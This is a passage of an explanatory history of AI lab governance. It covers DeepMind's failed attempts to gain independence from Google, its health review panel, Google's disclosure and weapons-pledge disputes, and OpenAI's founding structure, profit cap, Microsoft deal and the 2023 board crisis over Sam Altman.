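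A global interest company would have gone further than the public benefit corporation that OpenAI and Anthropic later chose, because it would have had no shareholders whose interests the directors had to weigh. Nobody could have taken it over by buying stock or received dividends that depended on releasing a product early. Control would have passed to the members. Alphabet would have kept much of its power if it had chosen most of them. If the founders had chosen them instead, the company might not have been accountable to anyone outside their circle.

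A company without shares also cannot raise money by selling them, and DeepMind's founders planned to raise $5 billion from outside Google. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion of it, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book. For the money to go into a global interest company, the other backers would have had to accept never receiving a dividend. Even the full $5 billion would not have been enough to free DeepMind, because Google owned the technology and did not have to sell it.

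At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told their staff that they planned to break away from Google. A term sheet followed in 2018, with $15 billion of funding over ten years. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the binding contracts, and either side can normally still withdraw. The founders never reached a final agreement.

The $15 billion came to $1.5 billion a year, which looked generous when DeepMind had lost £282 million in 2017 and would lose £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. But DeepMind's costs kept growing. It used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses in the five years to 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year, according to its British filings. Anthropic spent about two-thirds of the $15 billion on compute in three months of 2026.

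An independent DeepMind would therefore probably have needed new money by the mid-2020s, from Google or another funder. Its charter could have stopped a funder from buying votes, but not from attaching conditions to further funding, as OpenAI's investors did in 2024.

### Why Google refused

Accounts differ on where the opposition came from. Several people familiar with the early discussions say that senior Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, then the chief financial officer, opposed a separate DeepMind from the start. The executives argued that AI was too important to Alphabet's strategy to let DeepMind be independent, and that DeepMind's only customer was Google, while Waymo could expect many kinds of outside customers.

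If DeepMind had been cut off from Google in 2018, it would have had no other customers to support it. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, less than a fifth of what it lost that year. Its revenue later grew to more than $7.8 billion over the five years to 2024, but all of it still came from inside Alphabet.

Suleyman gives a different account, in which Alphabet was willing to experiment until an unrelated project failed. In the spring of 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, which Suleyman says had taken two years to set up. The council could not block a project, and its members would have seen only what Google chose to show them. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that it lasted barely more than a week.

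Several of the members were controversial, especially Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose remarks about gay and transgender people many critics considered bigoted. Campaigners pressed the other members to resign, and several did. Suleyman says Alphabet's leaders then became wary of the global interest company because they expected the same fight over who would sit on its board.

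The council's collapse probably explains less than Suleyman suggests. Alphabet's executives had been objecting to a spin-out for years by then, and the talks continued for two years afterwards. He had also helped create the council, so he had reason to see its failure as a turning point. Still, the timing was bad for DeepMind because the term sheet had not yet become a final contract, and anyone at Alphabet who disliked it could now point to a public embarrassment.

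By 2021 Google was telling DeepMind that a structure like a nonprofit's made no sense after all the money Google had put in, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. In late April Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the effort was over. DeepMind's founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

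Hassabis also told staff that the Advanced Technology Review Council, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review their work from then on. It was unclear whether the original board still existed. Seven years earlier, in 2014, the founders had obtained a promise that Google would not control AGI alone. DeepMind said publicly that it still had "operational autonomy". That term means freedom to run its daily work, which is compatible with Google making the final decisions.

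### What each side could threaten

If the talks failed, Google would still own DeepMind's intellectual property and hold the researchers' employment contracts. The founders could not take the code with them if they left, and a new company would have had to start again without Google's computers.

DeepMind's main leverage was that its researchers might leave. Hodson found that many of them felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google was better off having them work for it at arm's length than losing them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, especially when its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

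This may not have been enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that losing DeepMind's core researchers would have cost Google $10 billion, and that Google saw a 10% chance of losing them if it refused to make the lab independent. Refusing would then have cost it $1 billion on average, so Google should have given way only if it valued control at less than that. Executives who thought AI too strategic to let go would have valued control at far more. To change Google's decision, the founders would have had to make a mass departure look much more likely.

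Several things made a departure look unlikely. The founders and early employees had to stay to collect part of what they had earned from the 2014 sale, and a source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' payments by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth about £100 million. Hodson judged that he cared about money only as a means to his life's work, but Google was paying for that work, which gave him another reason to stay. Few of his colleagues were leaving either. Hodson counted three AI engineers who had left in the first months of 2019.

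Google could also keep people without giving up control, by paying them well and letting them choose their own research. The negotiation may have helped too, whether or not Google intended it to, because researchers who expected DeepMind to become independent had a reason to stay. According to Axios, lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to let DeepMind go. Their fees were surely small compared with the cost of losing the team.

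Delay favoured Google in other ways. Hassabis's position was strongest before the sale, when he could still refuse to sign. Each year of funding after that made DeepMind more expensive to run and strengthened Google's claim to the results. Hassabis also lost an ally in December 2019, when Larry Page, a Google co-founder who had long been interested in AI and sympathetic to DeepMind, was succeeded as Alphabet's chief executive by Sundar Pichai. The talks ended 16 months later.

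OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to far greater effect in November 2023, against a board that had no other researchers to fall back on. DeepMind's researchers made no such public threat, and Google had a second AI lab, Google Brain, which would have carried on without them.

A later dispute suggests that who threatens to leave matters more than how many do. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes Turner's attempt to stop Google from selling AI to the American military without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner, a research scientist at the lab, thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to ten people who were hard to replace, or even to one. The most obvious such person was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and about 250 employees signed a petition that Turner addressed to him. Google signed the military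 contract anyway, in April 2026. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have said publicly that they resigned over it.

### A seat at the table

Hassabis has since concluded that safety is not about governance structures, and that having a say in decisions works better. Events after 2021 give this view some support. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Pichai merged Google Brain into DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of both, giving him a say over nearly all of Google's advanced AI. Project Mario's designs would have covered only DeepMind. Google Brain, whose researchers had invented the kind of neural network behind today's language models, could still have built AGI under Google's sole control. A spin-out would also have turned one competitor into two, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, adding teams usually increases the danger.

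Independence would not necessarily have spread control very widely either. People who know Hassabis say he wanted autonomy partly because he believed he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. In a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders, Musk worried that DeepMind wanted to create "one mind to rule the world".

Around 2019, according to several people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed a pact to Hassabis over dinner. If either lab came close to AGI, it would tell the other and they would work together, so that neither had to cut corners to win. Hassabis turned it down, preferring to go on alone. He may have had good reasons to doubt that such a promise would hold, but the pact would have limited DeepMind's control of AGI in the same way that he was asking Google to limit its control.

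The failure of Project Mario is poor evidence against governance structures, because the ones DeepMind proposed were never tried. DeepMind never had a nine-seat board that could outvote Alphabet, and the global interest company never existed. DeepMind tried to obtain these things from Google after Google already owned it, and failed. A founder could reasonably draw the opposite lesson from the one Hassabis drew, and insist on a binding structure before taking the money.

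Influence from inside Google has been tested at least once. As the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer instead. Turner sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it before Google signed the final contract, which Turner says contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

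This is one employee's account, and Turner warns readers that they cannot check its descriptions of private conversations. Hassabis may have argued for limits in meetings that Turner knew nothing about. If he did, he lost, and outsiders have no vote or written objection that would show it. A formal board can also lose an argument, but it can be required to record and explain its decision.

Suleyman, who left Google in 2022 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, drew a different conclusion from the same negotiation and put more hope in regulation, which a company's owners cannot simply decline. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent a huge amount of his ten years at DeepMind trying to build in outside oversight, and that "naturally, power doesn't want that". Asked for a realistic next step that a lab could take to give the public more say, he admitted that he was stuck. Like Hassabis, though,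 he thought that people who care about safety have to be building the technology in order to influence it, and he was running his own AI start-up at the time of the interview.

Unlike laws and charters, which can outlast the people who argued for them, an executive's influence depends on holding the job. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, by choice according to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). He remains chairman, but the unit's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive (Fortune, 2026).

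## Outside review, research culture and products at DeepMind

DeepMind stayed part of Google after the independence talks failed, but for years it had little in common with the rest of the company. Its founders had combined a start-up's ambition with a university's habits, and Google funded the lab. This combination changed after 2022, when Google needed products from the lab quickly.

### A lab without customers

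In DeepMind's early days, the founders asked potential recruits whether they wanted to "build brains", according to a Reuters investigation carried by bdnews24 (2025). They had a ten-year plan to develop a program with the thinking power of a rodent, and for much of that period the company had no product to sell. Hassabis kept attending university lectures and often took staff with him. He told employees that he was a scientist first and an entrepreneur second.

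Google's money allowed these habits to survive the sale by covering more than $9.6 billion of DeepMind's operating expenses in the five years to 2024. DeepMind recorded more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the same period, but one Alphabet company was paying another, so the figure is a poor guide to what the work would have earned on the open market. Having no outside customers meant that none could leave if DeepMind behaved badly, but also that none pressed it to release something early.

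Hassabis used that freedom to choose problems for their scientific importance. Three people familiar with the effort told Reuters that he made winning a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives, though Google says the prize was never an end in itself. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won him a share of the 2024 chemistry prize, and DeepMind gave the technology to millions of scientists for free. A project to apply AI to financial trading, which had more than 20 researchers and engineers, faded while he focused on other work. An owner that needed quick returns would probably have put the trading project first.

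### Hospital records and an unusual panel

DeepMind first got into trouble by acting like a start-up. In July 2015 the lab began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), on an app called Streams. It alerted doctors and nurses to sudden kidney damage, using a standard NHS formula and no AI. The trust gave DeepMind data on 1.6 million people without their consent, as ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* reported.

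In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the trust had broken that law by handing over patients' details to test the app. The trust was legally at fault because it controlled the data, while DeepMind only processed it on the trust's behalf. DeepMind still accepted some blame, saying that in its hurry it had been "almost exclusively focused on building tools that nurses and doctors wanted" and had underestimated the rules on patient data.

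By then DeepMind was already trying an ambitious form of outside review. When it launched its health division in February 2016, it appointed nine unpaid reviewers under Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. Huppert writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that they signed no confidentiality agreements, could see anything except confidential patient information, and had a budget for their own investigations. DeepMind required an annual report from them but had no say over its contents.

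The reviewers hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the physical protection of the data centre, and published the results in full, including a few minor flaws. Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit. It replied that it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

Critics thought the panel was too lenient. The panel's lawyers had concluded that DeepMind broke no law, and the privacy campaign group medConfidential, in *Initial comment on the Google DeepMind Independent Reviewers report*, accused the reviewers of avoiding everything DeepMind had done wrong. The panel was not fully independent, because DeepMind paid for its investigations and, under rules agreed in 2018, the lab's head of applied AI had the final say on new members.

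The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) identified the arrangement's main weakness in its second annual report. The panel asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's promises if Alphabet ordered DeepMind Health to break them or a new chief executive wanted to drop them. Many of the promises went further than the law required, so no court would enforce them. The panel recommended finding ways to make them dependable even after "decisions taken by their owners".

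The reviewers also gave an example of how vague such promises could be. DeepMind Health's website said that data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, but its breast-screening research was going to use a Google cloud service. The reviewers considered Google's cloud secure and had seen no plan to use patient data for advertising. They wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what it had promised.

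King (2018) replied the same month in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, thanking the panel for holding the company to account. He listed improvements covering the business model, patient data and public engagement, but none would have stopped Alphabet from overriding a promise.

Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) presented the move as a way to help patients around the world and did not mention the reviewers. The transfer also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to create a similar body or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

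### Did outside review fail?

Huppert considers the experiment a mixed success. DeepMind Health greatly improved its work with patients and its clinical evidence, but the panel did not persuade the public to trust the company. Journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they treated each criticism as a hint of something worse. Because the reviewers had no confidentiality agreements, DeepMind could not tell them about Alphabet plans covered by such agreements, so they knew little about the company that would decide DeepMind Health's future. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reports that some members also questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations.

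Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council provides much weaker evidence because it lasted little more than a week in 2019 and ended before it had reviewed anything. The outcry over its members shows that the choice of reviewers can destroy a body's legitimacy. Google had picked the members itself, so a dispute about one of them quickly called its own judgment into question.

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, objected more generally that outside overseers serve their own ends. Musk is a good example, since he hosted the 2015 meeting of DeepMind's ethics board and then helped start a competitor. The objection fits the health reviewers poorly, because even when Google's takeover was ending their panel, Huppert said he was confident that Google would handle the data judiciously, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. A reviewer who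 depends on the company for reappointment may be too friendly to it. Executives have their own interests too, so Brin's objection better supports choosing reviewers carefully than leaving every decision to insiders.

The panel's end therefore shows an owner's power more clearly than it shows any failure of review. Google left the panel with nothing to review by moving the work to another part of the company, so it did not have to refute the panel's findings or dismiss its members. Competition is a weak explanation, because this happened four years before ChatGPT and no rival was forcing Google to give up outside scrutiny of a hospital app.

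DeepMind could have made the panel harder to remove by writing it into its contracts with the hospitals. Each hospital would then have had a right to outside review, whichever Alphabet company ran the service. The hospitals had some bargaining power, since Streams was useless without their data and staff.

### The chatbot Google kept back

With language models, however, Google's ownership at first led to caution. In 2017 Google Brain published the Transformer, the design behind these models. AI researchers normally published such work to advance the field and attract talent. OpenAI built on the design, while Google was reluctant to release a chatbot of its own. Some Alphabet leaders have since called that a missed opportunity.

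A false answer could do more damage to Google, whose search business depended on people trusting its results, than to a start-up with little to lose. Google was also able to wait. Its delay kept an unreliable technology in the laboratory for longer, whether Google was concerned for the public or for its own reputation.

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 ended that caution. Google declared a "code red" and rushed to catch up. In its hurry, it ran an advertisement for its AI that contained false information and released an image generator that depicted Nazi soldiers as Black. Google's owners and chief executive had not changed, so the arrival of a successful competitor best explains the shift. But DeepMind was drawn into the race because Google owned it, since an independent lab with no search engine to defend might have stayed out.

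When DeepMind and Google Brain merged in April 2023, Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that building AI safely required greater speed and simpler decision-making. He also announced a scientific board with members from across the merged organisation to oversee the direction of research, but he did not announce any outside reviewers.

Later reorganisations brought research still closer to products. Google's *Building for our AI future*, published a year after the merger, credited the merger with accelerating the Gemini models and announced further changes to help the company work faster. The team behind the Gemini app then joined DeepMind, partly to allow "fast deployment of our new models", according to Google's *The AI opportunity*. The arrangement has one advantage for safety, because a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw works in the same organisation as the people who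 can fix the product. However, the executive who decides whether to delay a release is also responsible for getting it out on time.

DeepMind also became less open about its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The commercial reason was obvious, since OpenAI had built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google researchers had published. Holding papers back may also keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but it gives outside scientists less time to find mistakes before a product reaches the public.

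### A late safety report

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as releasing a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Google called the March version a preview and said in May that a fuller report would accompany the final version.

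In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside organisations that did the testing. Google was three weeks late with even a short report by the lawmakers' definition, but it was on time if a preview doesn't count as a release.

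Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had checked the model. People used the model for three weeks before outsiders could read the test results, though the delay does not show that Google skipped any tests.

Other labs also disclosed too little that spring. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, and OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Google and Meta are listed corporations and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, yet all three cut back on disclosure, so competition explains the lapse better than Google's ownership of DeepMind does.

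### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after a staff backlash over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. In a blog post at the time, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition. The Pentagon contract that Turner had tried to change followed 14 months later and allowed the military to use Gemini on classified networks.

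Google was not unusual in wanting the business. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products. Companies were under pressure to agree, but they could still refuse. Because Google owned DeepMind, DeepMind could not make that choice for itself. It had no charter of its own to keep the pledge in force after Google abandoned it, and more than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, could only sign a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

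In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff tried to gain more leverage by forming a union, the first formal attempt at a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service instead. Unlike the health panel, a union can apply for compulsory recognition under British law, and Google could not then dissolve it through a reorganisation. But compulsory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so it would not give staff a vote on military contracts.

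### The change of leadership in August 2026

By the summer of 2026, Google was behind again. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and two of the company's best-known researchers had left in one week in June, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because "it is a race". Tired staff are more likely to make mistakes, and it is easier to shorten a safety check when the model is already late.

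On 5 August Hassabis handed the lab to Kavukcuoglu and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu had already been reporting directly to Pichai since June 2025, when he became Google's chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and freedom over its research. Leaders in Google's cloud business seem to have expected closer ties. In *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, Cai cites a source who said they welcomed the appointment as good for sales. Cai also reports that Hassabis will have few direct subordinates.

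Jeff Dean left on the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. DeepMind's founders had wanted the same freedom, but because Dean was starting a new company, Google could invest in it without giving up anything it already owned.

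Competition gave Pichai a strong reason to change DeepMind's leadership, and because Alphabet owned the lab, he did not need an outside board's consent. In their messages to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), Pichai and Hassabis described Hassabis's new role as advising on models, research and the future of AGI. They did not explain who would decide if Hassabis thought a model was too dangerous to release and Kavukcuoglu disagreed. Kavukcuoglu oversees the models and reports to Pichai, so Pichai would presumably decide.

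## OpenAI from its founding to the failed dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google that no shareholder could control. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that "someone other than Google" should do it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world but pay its researchers like start-up employees. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages published largely because Musk later sued OpenAI.

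A month later Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the internet entrepreneurs Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology, and the five would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. Musk agreed to everything. Under the plan, five wealthy men would have controlled AGI instead of Google's shareholders, and nobody could have outvoted them.

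Altman proposed some restraints in his early emails. Researchers would receive a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk already had doubts about the nonprofit structure, and suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

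The new lab immediately had to compete for researchers. Altman heard in December that DeepMind was about to make his recruits enormous counteroffers, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, had turned down $6 million a year from Google, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. His early funding totaled $38 million, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

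### The fight over control in 2017

OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 convinced its founders that progress depended on bigger computers. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the lab needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. (OpenAI now plans to spend more than 80 times that on compute and infrastructure by 2030.) The founders and Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money.

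They then fell out over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published much of the negotiation while Musk was suing it, and chose which messages to include, but Musk set out his plan for the board in his own emails. He would appoint four directors and the common shareholders would elect three, who would at first be Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. With 16 members, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, reported that he was also very reluctant to compromise on owning 50% to 60% of the shares.

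Musk's proposed rule for adding directors could have stopped the board from growing. All but one of the directors would have had to approve each new member, so any two could have blocked a candidate. Since Musk would have appointed four of the first seven directors, his majority could have lasted as long as his appointees wanted. The email was a rough sketch, and he said he wrote it while very tired. A final contract might have fixed this problem.

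On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had insisted on control throughout the negotiation. They reminded him of his fear that Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, and argued against building a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders had once asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it. Musk answered that he might pass it to his children, Wang reports.

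Musk replied to the email nine minutes later, saying that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI says that he had already withheld money during the talks and that Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime. In October, according to OpenAI, Zilis told Sutskever and Brockman that Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board as a sign of their commitment. Musk later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and left in February 2018.

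In the September email, Sutskever and Brockman were suspicious of Altman too, and asked why he needed the title of chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also criticised themselves for neglecting the question of control because they had been thinking about their own financial returns. Their worry was probably sincere, since they said they would give up equity and personal control if working with Musk required it. But people can honestly fear concentrated power and still prefer solutions that leave them, or someone they trust, in charge. Musk's fear of DeepMind had led him to demand a majority, and Altman's resistance to Musk ended with Altman running the company.

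Musk had also argued during the talks that Sutskever and Brockman's greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual.

### The promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this economic standard without matching people at everything they can do. In the Charter, OpenAI also declares that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity.

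The Charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, this promise amounts to lower enmity. But the Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. A lab can therefore keep competing if it believes it is ahead or trusts none of its rivals. The pact that an OpenAI executive offered Hassabis around 2019 would have required both labs to tell each other when they were close to AGI, which might have made the promise easier to apply.

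OpenAI has become less enthusiastic about the Charter's promise to stop competing. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further, but does not promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The promise was still in the Charter on the company's website in June 2026, so OpenAI had not clearly withdrawn it. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The Charter had put more weight on the risk that competition would leave no time for safety. Competition could have both effects, so a lab that stopped competing to allow more time for safety might also make a concentration of power more likely.

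### How the profit cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars that donors were not going to provide. In March it created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits without running it. OpenAI made its nonprofit the general partner and its investors and employees the limited partners (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company, and because a nonprofit has no shareholders, no investor could vote the directors out.

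OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions, including those about payouts, where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if that cost them their entire stake.

The partnership also capped each investor's returns and gave anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, the cap on a $10 million investment would take effect only after $1 billion in returns. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was down to single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online note. The table compares a cap of 100 times with a hypothetical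 cap of five times for the same $10 million investment.

| Returns earned by the stake | Investor keeps, 100x cap | Nonprofit gets, 100x cap | Investor keeps, 5x cap | Nonprofit gets, 5x cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $50 million | $450 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $50 million | $950 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $50 million | $4.95 billion |

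OpenAI later explained that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophic. A cap removes that incentive only once investors expect to reach it. If an investor put in $10 million and has received $500 million, a cap of 100 times still lets them gain from every extra dollar, so they have the usual reasons to want a fast release, whereas a cap of five times would have ended their gains at $50 million.

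### What Microsoft received

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company was handing over much of its core AI development to OpenAI and becoming heavily dependent on it, so he wanted access to the resulting intellectual property. By 2023 Microsoft had exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its own engineers at OpenAI.

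The 2023 agreement also capped Microsoft's return at $92 billion, about seven times its investment. From 2025 the unpaid part of the cap would rise by 20% a year, on top of inflation. If nothing had been paid, the first increase would add $18.4 billion and four would bring the cap to about $191 billion before inflation, so Microsoft's return may never reach it. The nonprofit would receive whatever was left after every investor had reached its cap.

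The nonprofit had its own target of $6.08 billion. This was about 2.2% of all the targets combined, which came to $275 billion according to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify. Schizer doubted that Microsoft's contribution was worth 15 times as much as the nonprofit's. Nadella replied that Microsoft had taken a large risk and could have ended up with nothing, Luciano-Adams reports.

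OpenAI told the public that Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and that the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Under those terms, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable system by declaring that it was AGI. But Musk's lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. If so, the board had lost much of this power before the crisis that November. Even if the board had kept the power, using it would have meant a conflict with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers.

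### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 several directors had left the board, leaving six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until the board no longer had a majority obviously friendly to Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of turning executives against one another. Most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a form that would disappear, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions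 if he heard about them.

On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave the public no examples.

Examples came out later. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight and that the directors doubted they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive the board.

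Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one. Schizer said no nonprofit board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Sutskever had heard the accusation from Murati, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

The board lost control within days. Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and by 18 November Microsoft's lawyers were preparing documents for a new company to employ them. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella was willing to pay up to $29 billion. Investors, who had no vote, pressed for Altman's return. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati, whom the board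 had made interim chief executive, was in touch with Altman about his return. When he asked her by text whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that the others supported this much more than he did. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner says his account is false and that she did not arrange the call with Anthropic. Practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing, so the idea was less strange than it may have looked to staff.

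Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever had changed his mind and voted to bring him back. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

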